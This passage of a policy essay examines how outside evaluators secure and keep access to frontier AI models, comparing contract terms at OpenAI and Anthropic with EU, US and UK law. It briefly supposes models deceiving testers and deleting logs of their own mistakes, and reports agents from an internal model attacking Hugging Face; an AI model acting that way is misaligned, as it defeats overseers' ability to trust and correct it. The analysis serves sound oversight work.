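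The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. For example, if Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers in 20% of trials and the released one did so in 2%, the committee would learn both figures, but the public would learn only the lower one.

### How the agreements compare with Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

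Critics who spoke to NPR objected mainly to the limits on talking to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not an approved contact approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

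OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

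The lack of standards is a reason to start carefully, but Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and still encouraged its employees to talk freely to METR. OpenAI's approved list gives employees some of the clarity that Korbak and colleagues had asked for, since nobody on it has to guess whether a conversation is allowed, but it does so by leaving most employees off.

On other points, OpenAI's terms look stronger than what is known of Anthropic's. They give Transluce a written route for complaints and allow it to publish a list of refused requests. Сизов describes nothing similar in METR's agreement with Anthropic.

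### Clauses on depth, length and later models

An evaluator that wants reliable access needs a contract that specifies what access it will get and for how long. Unless the contract sets a minimum depth of access, a provider can keep the evaluator's account open but take away the useful parts, such as the model's reasoning or a planned line of inquiry. Anthropic did this during METR's autumn study when it dropped the check on how it divided its computing power.

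A contract can define the depth of an evaluator's access with a list or by comparison with the provider's own staff. OpenAI and Transluce used a list, which is easy to enforce but goes out of date if OpenAI builds a new monitoring system. Anthropic compares METR's tools with those of its own risk assessment teams, so METR should get a new system when they do, but it could also lose access if Anthropic restricted those teams. The safest clause would combine the two, with a fixed list as the minimum. The provider would then have less freedom to tighten security, because it could no longer respond to a leak elsewhere in the company by quietly cutting off its evaluators.

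A **fixed term** prevents the provider from ending the work early only if the contract also limits early termination. Six weeks of access that the provider can't cut short is more secure than "ongoing" access that it can end at any time. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo Research has four months, while Сизов mentions no end date for METR's access at Anthropic. A longer term uses more of the provider's staff time, workspace and computing power.

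A fixed term can also put pressure on the evaluator, which may be writing its report while hoping for another contract. Transluce's six weeks will end around mid-January. It and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms, so Transluce will probably write its findings while OpenAI is deciding how much access to offer next. They could reduce that pressure by settling the next contract before Transluce hands over its draft.

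A clause **covering later models** would prevent a provider from letting outsiders test one model and then withholding its successor. The clause has to define "model" carefully, because the provider could otherwise avoid it by giving a new checkpoint an old name. It might cover any model that the company plans to release or has used internally for more than 30 days. Transluce has only a stated intention of a follow-up, and METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

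A guaranteed testing period before release is probably the most burdensome clause for a provider, because it can delay a launch. Anthropic launched two models within three weeks in September. An evaluator with a right to ten business days with each model before release would have been testing for most of that period, and any problem with its schedule could have delayed a launch. The contract could limit the delay by letting the provider launch on time if the evaluator isn't ready.

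Providers do invite evaluators back. METR, for example, lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic has wanted METR's involvement so far, but they don't oblige it to invite METR again.

### Clauses on ending access

Limiting **termination to stated causes** would prevent a provider from removing an evaluator over a finding the provider disliked. The causes might be a serious leak of the provider's information, work for a competitor, persistent poor work, or a legal order. The contract should also state that an unfavourable finding is never a cause. OpenAI has accepted a similar rule for Apollo Research's redactions, and the two organisations could extend it to termination.

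The wording of a security clause determines which incidents allow a provider to end the relationship. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A provider could have ended the relationship over either incident if its contract allowed termination for "any security incident", but apparently not if the contract required "a serious breach of the provider's confidential information".

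The provider's cost is that it may have to keep working with people it no longer trusts, or defend its reasons to someone else.

A clause requiring **notice and time to remedy** would stop a provider from immediately ending access over a problem the evaluator could fix. Ordinary business contracts often give the party in breach a few weeks to fix it. An evaluator accused of careless security might get ten business days to replace its laptops and retrain its staff. The provider would still need the power to suspend risky access immediately, but the clause should limit a suspension to the people or systems affected and require a review within days.

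Giving notice of termination creates a risk for the provider even when nobody has leaked anything, because a disgruntled evaluator could copy documents during the notice period. The risk is lower if evaluators work on the provider's own devices, as Transluce's staff will.

**Outside dispute resolution** keeps the provider from ruling on its own complaint. Transluce must take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so the process is only partly external. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers oversight and dispute resolution in its general protocols.

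A contract might send disputes over withdrawn access to an outside arbitrator who is named in advance, signs a confidentiality agreement, and must decide within five business days. The provider would have to show its evidence to an outsider and might lose. The arbitrator would also need the power to order the provider to restore access, because money doesn't help an evaluator that has missed the chance to test a model before launch. If the provider ignored the order, the evaluator would still have to ask a court to enforce it, which could take months.

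If a government imposes a ban like the one in June, the contract can at most require the provider to tell the evaluator promptly and to resume access when the ban ends.

### Clauses that outlast access

Confidentiality duties normally continue after a contract ends. If the right to publish does not, a provider can silence an evaluator by terminating the contract early. A right to publish after termination would prevent this by allowing the evaluator to report everything it had found up to that day. The same redaction rules would apply, and the provider would be treated as consenting if it did not respond by a set deadline.

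The right to publish is of little use if the provider has taken back the laptop that holds the evidence. METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI both use the provider's equipment. The contract could therefore require the provider to preserve transcripts and notes, and to let the evaluator consult them under supervision until it publishes. Alternatively, the provider and evaluator could deposit an encrypted copy with a third party. The provider would have to accept that a study it had stopped halfway might still appear, perhaps before anyone had corrected its mistakes.

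Giving evaluators the right to **disclose any withdrawal** would prevent providers from ending access silently. The contract could simply let the evaluator publish the date, the access that ended, the reason the provider gave, and whether the evaluator disputes that reason. There is a precedent in the rules for companies listed in the United States. A company that changes its auditor has to announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with that description.

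The main drawback for the provider is embarrassment, which is sometimes unfair because readers may suspect wrongdoing even when a contract ended over a budget. The evaluator gets a right that it can use without an arbitrator or a court. Transluce's right to report refused requests comes close, but it does not clearly cover access that OpenAI grants and later withdraws. Apollo Research calls its own right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot.

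The table below draws on Сизов's report for METR's agreement with Anthropic, Transluce's announcement for Transluce, and accounts by Mowshowitz and NPR for Apollo Research's terms. These are summaries, and the contracts may contain more.

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum depth | Yes, by comparison with Anthropic's risk teams | Yes, by list; OpenAI decides on extra requests | Yes, by list, for the first stage |
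| Fixed term | No end date mentioned | Six weeks | Four months |
| Later models | Not mentioned | Intended follow-up; details not settled | Not mentioned |
| Termination only for stated causes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Notice and time to remedy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside dispute resolution | Not mentioned | Partly; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Partly; OpenAI's protocols cover disputes |
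| Publication after termination | No veto on reports; early termination not mentioned | Editorial control; early termination not mentioned | Two reports; early termination not mentioned |
| Right to disclose withdrawal | Only a right to comment on redactions | Partly; can report refused requests | Partly; can explain its conditions and limitations |

### A critical report two weeks before launch

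Suppose an evaluator with a four-month contract finds that a new model deleted the logs of its own mistakes in 24 of 400 long coding tasks, or 6%. On 1 March it sends the provider a draft report. The provider plans to launch the model on 15 March and says it already has a fix, which the evaluator hopes to test. On 3 March the provider ends the evaluator's access, explaining only that it is reviewing its outside partnerships.

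| Date | Contract without the clauses | Contract with the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The evaluator hands back its laptops and loses its transcripts | The provider must name a permitted cause; access continues for ten business days, until 17 March |
| 4 March | The evaluator asks the provider to reconsider | The evaluator complains to the arbitrator and announces that it has received notice |
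| 8 March | No redaction review takes place | The provider's deadline for requesting redactions passes |
| 11 March | No reply is due | The arbitrator finds that a general review is not a permitted cause and cancels the termination |
| 15 March | The model launches, and the provider mentions that outsiders tested it | The model launches, and the evaluator publishes its report the same day |

Without the clauses, customers learn nothing about the deleted logs. The evaluator can't tell them because it is still bound by confidentiality and no longer has the right to publish.

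The clauses also give the evaluator time to test the fix. Suppose it runs 100 tasks on the corrected model and sees one deletion. If the deletion rate were still 6%, the chance of seeing at most one would be only about 1.5%, so the fix has probably helped. The provider gets outside confirmation of this, which it could not have got if it had ended the work.

The result would be different if the provider had a real cause. If someone had stolen an evaluator's laptop on 2 March, the provider could suspend that evaluator's access within the hour. The arbitrator might restore it a week later, once the evaluator had shown that the disk was encrypted. If the thief had obtained the model's training records, the arbitrator might uphold the termination. The evaluator would then lose the chance to test the fix but could still publish the result from the first 400 tasks.

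The clauses work best together. If the contract guaranteed only notice, the evaluator would get two more weeks of work but might not be able to publish the results. Without the notice clause, the evaluator could still report the 6% but would have no answer when the provider announced that it had fixed the problem.

Even a contract with every clause would not let the evaluator stop the launch or require the provider to sign another when the four months are up.

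### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own principles

A single evaluator may find it hard to insist on such terms. If three evaluators ask for the right to disclose a withdrawal of access and a fourth doesn't, the provider can choose the fourth. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed on minimum terms and all turned down contracts that didn't meet them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI. This should make the report easier to compare with other evaluators' work. For example, readers could see whether two reports with the same reassuring conclusion were based on the same access. But documenting conditions against a standard doesn't oblige a provider to meet them. A provider would have to meet AEF-1's conditions only if the contract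 included them or enough evaluators refused to work without them.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. The approach includes the right to disclose redactions, which METR used in its November report on Anthropic. In July, METR had outlined what outside investigations of AI incidents should answer, what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. OpenAI only partly followed that outline for the Hugging Face investigation.

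Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows that a provider can secure an evaluator without granting the access that the evaluator has publicly called necessary. On 29 September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it accepted a pilot with approved contacts and access that OpenAI had limited in advance. That may have been a sensible compromise, since Apollo Research will learn far more from four months inside the company than it could from an ordinary account. It was also open about the limits.

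### Gyges's objection

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". A company can't opt out of legally required oversight. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

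Gyges considers METR's lack of independence an even more serious problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company that employs thousands.

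The best reply is that METR's work can be useful even if METR has no power over Anthropic. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The comparison with bank supervision came from Amodei and Anthropic.

Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, makes a stronger version of this case. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers who trust them not to lie can check their scientific judgement. This would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. An evaluator with close ties to a company does less damage if outsiders can see the evidence and draw a harsher conclusion. Cotra argues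 that publication would also help AI companies, because social and legal barriers make it hard for them to share detailed safety information privately.

Cotra's reply depends on how much evidence an evaluator can publish. In the Hugging Face report, METR published its methods in an appendix, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared with most of its key evidence redacted. Readers of that assessment had to rely much more on METR's judgement, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more in that case.

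Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports a month after Gyges wrote. This answers part of Gyges's objection, because Anthropic can no longer block a report it dislikes, but it can still end the access METR would need for the next one. A fixed-term contract with a short list of permitted causes for termination would give METR some authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke at will, but only until the contract expired.

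### Who pays

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept free tokens for using their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR could have sold its allowance for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure METR would never do so. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers its computing costs but does not otherwise pay it.

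METR depends on donors for money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, or roughly $2 million for each of the 35 employees that Gyges counts. That should allow it to hire more people and survive the loss of any one company's goodwill. But Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but concedes there is no proof. Curi reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research.

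Anthropic does fund its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

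Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm as large as Accenture could probably manage without the evaluation fees, but might find it harder to replace a tool that so many of its staff use. A contract that secured such an evaluator's access to unreleased models would not protect its relationship with the provider as a customer.

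OpenAI's protocols also contain rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. Like pooled funding, such rules would make an evaluator's reports more credible. Neither would prevent a provider from ending an evaluator's access, because even evaluators paid entirely by a fund would still need the provider's permission to test its models.

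## Laws that could require access

A law can require providers to give testers access. The European Union has such a law, but it covers only EU officials and the experts they appoint, not independent testers such as METR or university researchers. In the United States and Britain, even government testers need the company's agreement.

### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

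The office can first ask a company for documents, under the power set out in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). If the documents don't settle whether the company is obeying the Act, the office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A formal warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists might prompt an evaluation.

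If a company reports that its new model never hides its mistakes and the AI Office doubts this, the Commission can demand access to the model. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may also question the company about its internal tests and safeguards. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

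*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission may ask for. Depending on the purpose, this can include the API, source code, weights, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also set a minimum speed, so a company couldn't comply by answering one prompt a minute.

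The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Where necessary, the Commission can make the company switch off logging, which would stop it from learning the test questions. Few evaluators could negotiate terms like these. It is less certain that the Commission can conduct interviews, which METR relied on at Anthropic. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials may question staff, but Article 92 mentions only access to the model and a dialogue with the provider.

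The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their ties to the industry, including any contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have the most relevant experience because they have worked with the companies.

An appointed expert has some security because only the Commission can end the appointment, though the provider can object to the choice. The regulation lists three grounds for ending it, which do not include an unfavourable finding: serious new doubts about the expert's independence, inadequate protection of confidential information, and clear proof from the provider that the expert never met the criteria.

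### Fines and market bans

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can fine a company for blocking an evaluation, regardless of its other conduct.

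Fines take time, so a company could release a model and its successor before paying one. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. That threat probably matters more than a fine to a provider about to launch.

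Neither sanction gives officials access if the company still refuses. A company could also keep a model out of the EU and argue that the Act no longer applied to it. Nor could the Commission protect its access against a US export ban like the one in June, because the company might then have to break one government's law to obey the other's.

### What the Commission has done so far

These powers may have helped the Commission get access even before they took effect. In the spring, OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure over Claude Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson promising to "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once enforcement began in August. Stan reports that Anthropic shared Mythos in June, after months of requests. Anthropic may have done so to avoid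 a formal demand, or because negotiations had finished.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the news site Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

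In September, a European Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of stronger measures, saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Virkkunen said the EU AI Office had asked companies about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's break-ins insufficient.

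*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office might have no right to examine some of the models that Apollo Research considers most important to test.

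The Commission was still gathering information in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission had announced no demand for access under Article 92, so nobody knows how a company would respond to one.

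### The Code of Practice

Private evaluators get more from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. The evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. The Code has two exceptions:

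- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already passed a full assessment.
- The company has searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception makes sense for minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. The second excuses the company from outside testing when testers are scarce, although the Commission could question the search if the company offered evaluators poor terms.

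The Code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

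This commitment provides both kinds of safe harbor, because suspending an account in response to a critical paper would be technical retaliation. It also sets a deadline, which Anthropic's disclosure policy lacks. But the company chooses the evaluators under criteria it publishes, and the same exception for similarly safe models applies. The commitment wouldn't help the linguist unless the company selected her. An evaluator might also struggle to prove that a company had retaliated by not inviting it back, since the Code doesn't guarantee anyone a place in the next round.

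If a company broke the promise, the evaluator could complain to the AI Office. The office could investigate the company and the Commission could fine it, but the Code doesn't give the evaluator a right to have its access restored.

### California and New York

American state laws require companies to disclose outside testing but not to arrange any. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most powerful models. These developers must publish a framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

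A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Companies may also withhold trade secrets and some security information from the published documents if they describe what they left out and why. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could violate it by calling a two-day test a thorough outside evaluation.

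New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but doesn't give the office a bank examiner's right to enter and inspect.

Disclosure could still help testers indirectly. If a company reports six weeks of outside testing for one model and none for its successor, journalists and customers can ask why. Evaluators whose contracts are confidential could cite the company's published report.

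### The federal review window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order created a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities.

Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified set of tests to identify such models. A company can ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give federal evaluators up to 30 days with the model before sharing it with "other trusted partners". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government can't block a launch and that nothing in the order makes companies wait for the evaluators to finish.

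Participation may become harder to refuse in practice, since federal agencies and their contractors are important customers. The White House may also ask for more than the order requires, as its September request about UK testers shows.

The public knows little about how the reviews work. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the administration would keep the framework private. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies or the trusted partners, and would have to take the White House's word for the results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber test could teach attackers or let companies train their models for it. The case for hiding which organisations receive early access seems weaker. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's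 New AI Executive Order* (2026) had raised concerns about accountability in June, though she thought few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures themselves.

CAISI's other tests also depend on voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its work focuses largely on national security. Another tester would need to check whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants, for example.

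### The Accord and Amodei's outline

On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
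2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Published accounts mention no minimum depth of access and no limit on dismissing the evaluator, so a company could probably comply by hiring a different firm each year.

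Seven companies had made a similar pledge to the White House in 2023, promising security tests "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller reported that the pledge didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, companies were still negotiating access with each evaluator.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed binding legislation for frontier AI companies based on five principles: testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, mandatory risk assessments, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself without human control, and government power over the pace of development.

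A law requiring access would remove one disincentive to invite evaluators. A company that gives them ten days before each launch falls ten days behind any rival that doesn't. If every company had to wait, none would be at a disadvantage. But the law would secure access only if it also settled who chose the evaluators and who could dismiss them.

The proposal met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

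The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to take part and supply code, weights and training data on request. They couldn't release a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

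### Britain

Britain has an experienced public tester, UK AISI, but no law entitles it to test models. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Parliament had passed none by September 2026, so UK AISI had no legal right to insist on testing when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without involving the institute.

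A British right of access would also have limits. The government could fine a company or restrict its sales in Britain, but Britain is a smaller market than the EU, and a company might delay its British launch rather than give access.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services, including social media platforms, to give independent researchers information about online safety. Ministers could use the Act as a model for AI testing, although Parliament would probably have to pass a new law.

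### Researchers' right to platform data

A law can give access to researchers whom a company hasn't chosen. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who pass a vetting process can get internal data to study systemic risks, such as how a platform's recommendations affect children.

An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also explain why she needs the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for many large platforms is Ireland's media regulator, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.

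The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the objection.

The most important difference from an AI company's access programme is how access ends. The regulator can terminate a researcher's access if it concludes that she no longer meets the conditions, but it must first tell her what it found and let her respond. The platform can report its concerns but has no right to terminate her access itself.

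If AI testers had the same right, the linguist could get access after roughly 20 weeks. AI companies can release several models in that time, so the approval would have to cover a provider's current model and its successors. It would also have to cover active testing, because Article 40 was written for people who analyse records that a platform already holds, while red teamers make the system produce new outputs.

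Researchers first applied for internal data in late October 2025, so enforcement to date mostly concerns a simpler right under the same article, which lets qualified researchers study platform data that is already public. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing this research. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made access too difficult. Researchers have also sued platforms in Germany, with mixed results.

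The X case shows that the right can be enforced, but the fine in December 2025 came too late to help a researcher whose funding ran out in 2024. A law for AI testers would need a way to restore access temporarily while the regulator investigated.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have much stronger rights. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and assigns teams of examiners to the largest ones year-round. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. They can read its records, question its managers and follow up on anything suspicious without negotiating a new agreement.

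A bank can't dismiss an examiner it dislikes. If it resists an examination, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove executives, and the bank can ultimately lose its licence. Deliberately obstructing an examination is also a crime. Banks help fund the agency through compulsory fees, so an examiner's salary doesn't depend on whether a bank approves of the findings.

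The public sees very little of what bank examiners find, because their reports are confidential and a bank generally may not publish its own. This protects banks from panics, since a public warning could make depositors withdraw their money. AI companies don't face that danger, so an AI law could allow far more findings to be published.

Permanent access doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it when it failed in 2023. They had seen serious problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

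### Three ways to design a right of access

Legislators could give the right to access AI models to a public body, to licensed private evaluators, or to any researcher who passes a vetting process. Different people could end the access under each option.

**A public body** can get the deepest access, because a government can impose secrecy on its own staff and punish a company that refuses. The company cannot end this arrangement, but the government can, by cutting the budget, replacing the director or deciding not to investigate. Neither METR nor the linguist would gain a right to test. They would depend on the public body to appoint them or investigate their concerns.

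**Licensed evaluators** would work more like financial auditors. The law would require each company to use a state-approved evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues discuss this arrangement under the name "independent verification organizations". If companies chose and paid their evaluators, they could favour lenient ones, and a licence would not give access to an evaluator that no company hired.

EU law on company auditors offers a partial solution to the problem of providers withdrawing access. A company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures doesn't count. An AI law could copy that rule and let a dismissed evaluator continue working while a regulator reviewed the case. To stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, the regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

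With **vetted researchers**, testing would cover the widest range of questions and depend least on any one institution. They would probably get shallower access, since no company could safely share its weights with hundreds of universities, but many tests don't need weights. The linguist, for example, needs only a stable model, a reasonable number of requests and an account that the provider can't close because of her prompts.

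| Design | Who can still end access | What the tester can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Public body, such as the EU AI Office | The government behind it; the provider, by leaving the market | Fine the provider or restrict its sales; no remedy against its own government's decisions |
| Licensed evaluators | The provider, unless the law limits dismissal; the regulator, by revoking the licence | Appeal to the regulator or a court, if the law allows |
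| Vetted researchers, as under Article 40 | The regulator, after hearing the researcher | Respond before the decision; complain to the regulator if the provider obstructs |

The three designs can work together. A public body might inspect weights and training records, licensed evaluators might test each major model before release, and vetted researchers might study the finished product. If one lost access or missed a problem, the others could continue their work.

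### Security

Every additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak. The AI Office could be an especially attractive target for spies, because it may demand the weights of several leading companies' models. Its power to switch off logging could add to the risk, since the company might not notice if someone misused an official's login.

The office can reduce this risk by testing on the provider's own computers instead of taking copies. It could also keep its own logs and give them to the provider after the evaluation, once the test questions no longer need protection. A useful rule in Article 40 requires a platform that raises a security problem to suggest another way to provide the data, so it can't use the problem as a reason to provide nothing.

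Security concerns are a better reason to limit who gets deep access than to refuse all researchers a right to test. Guaranteeing that a researcher can keep an ordinary account would add almost no risk.

### The shortage of testers

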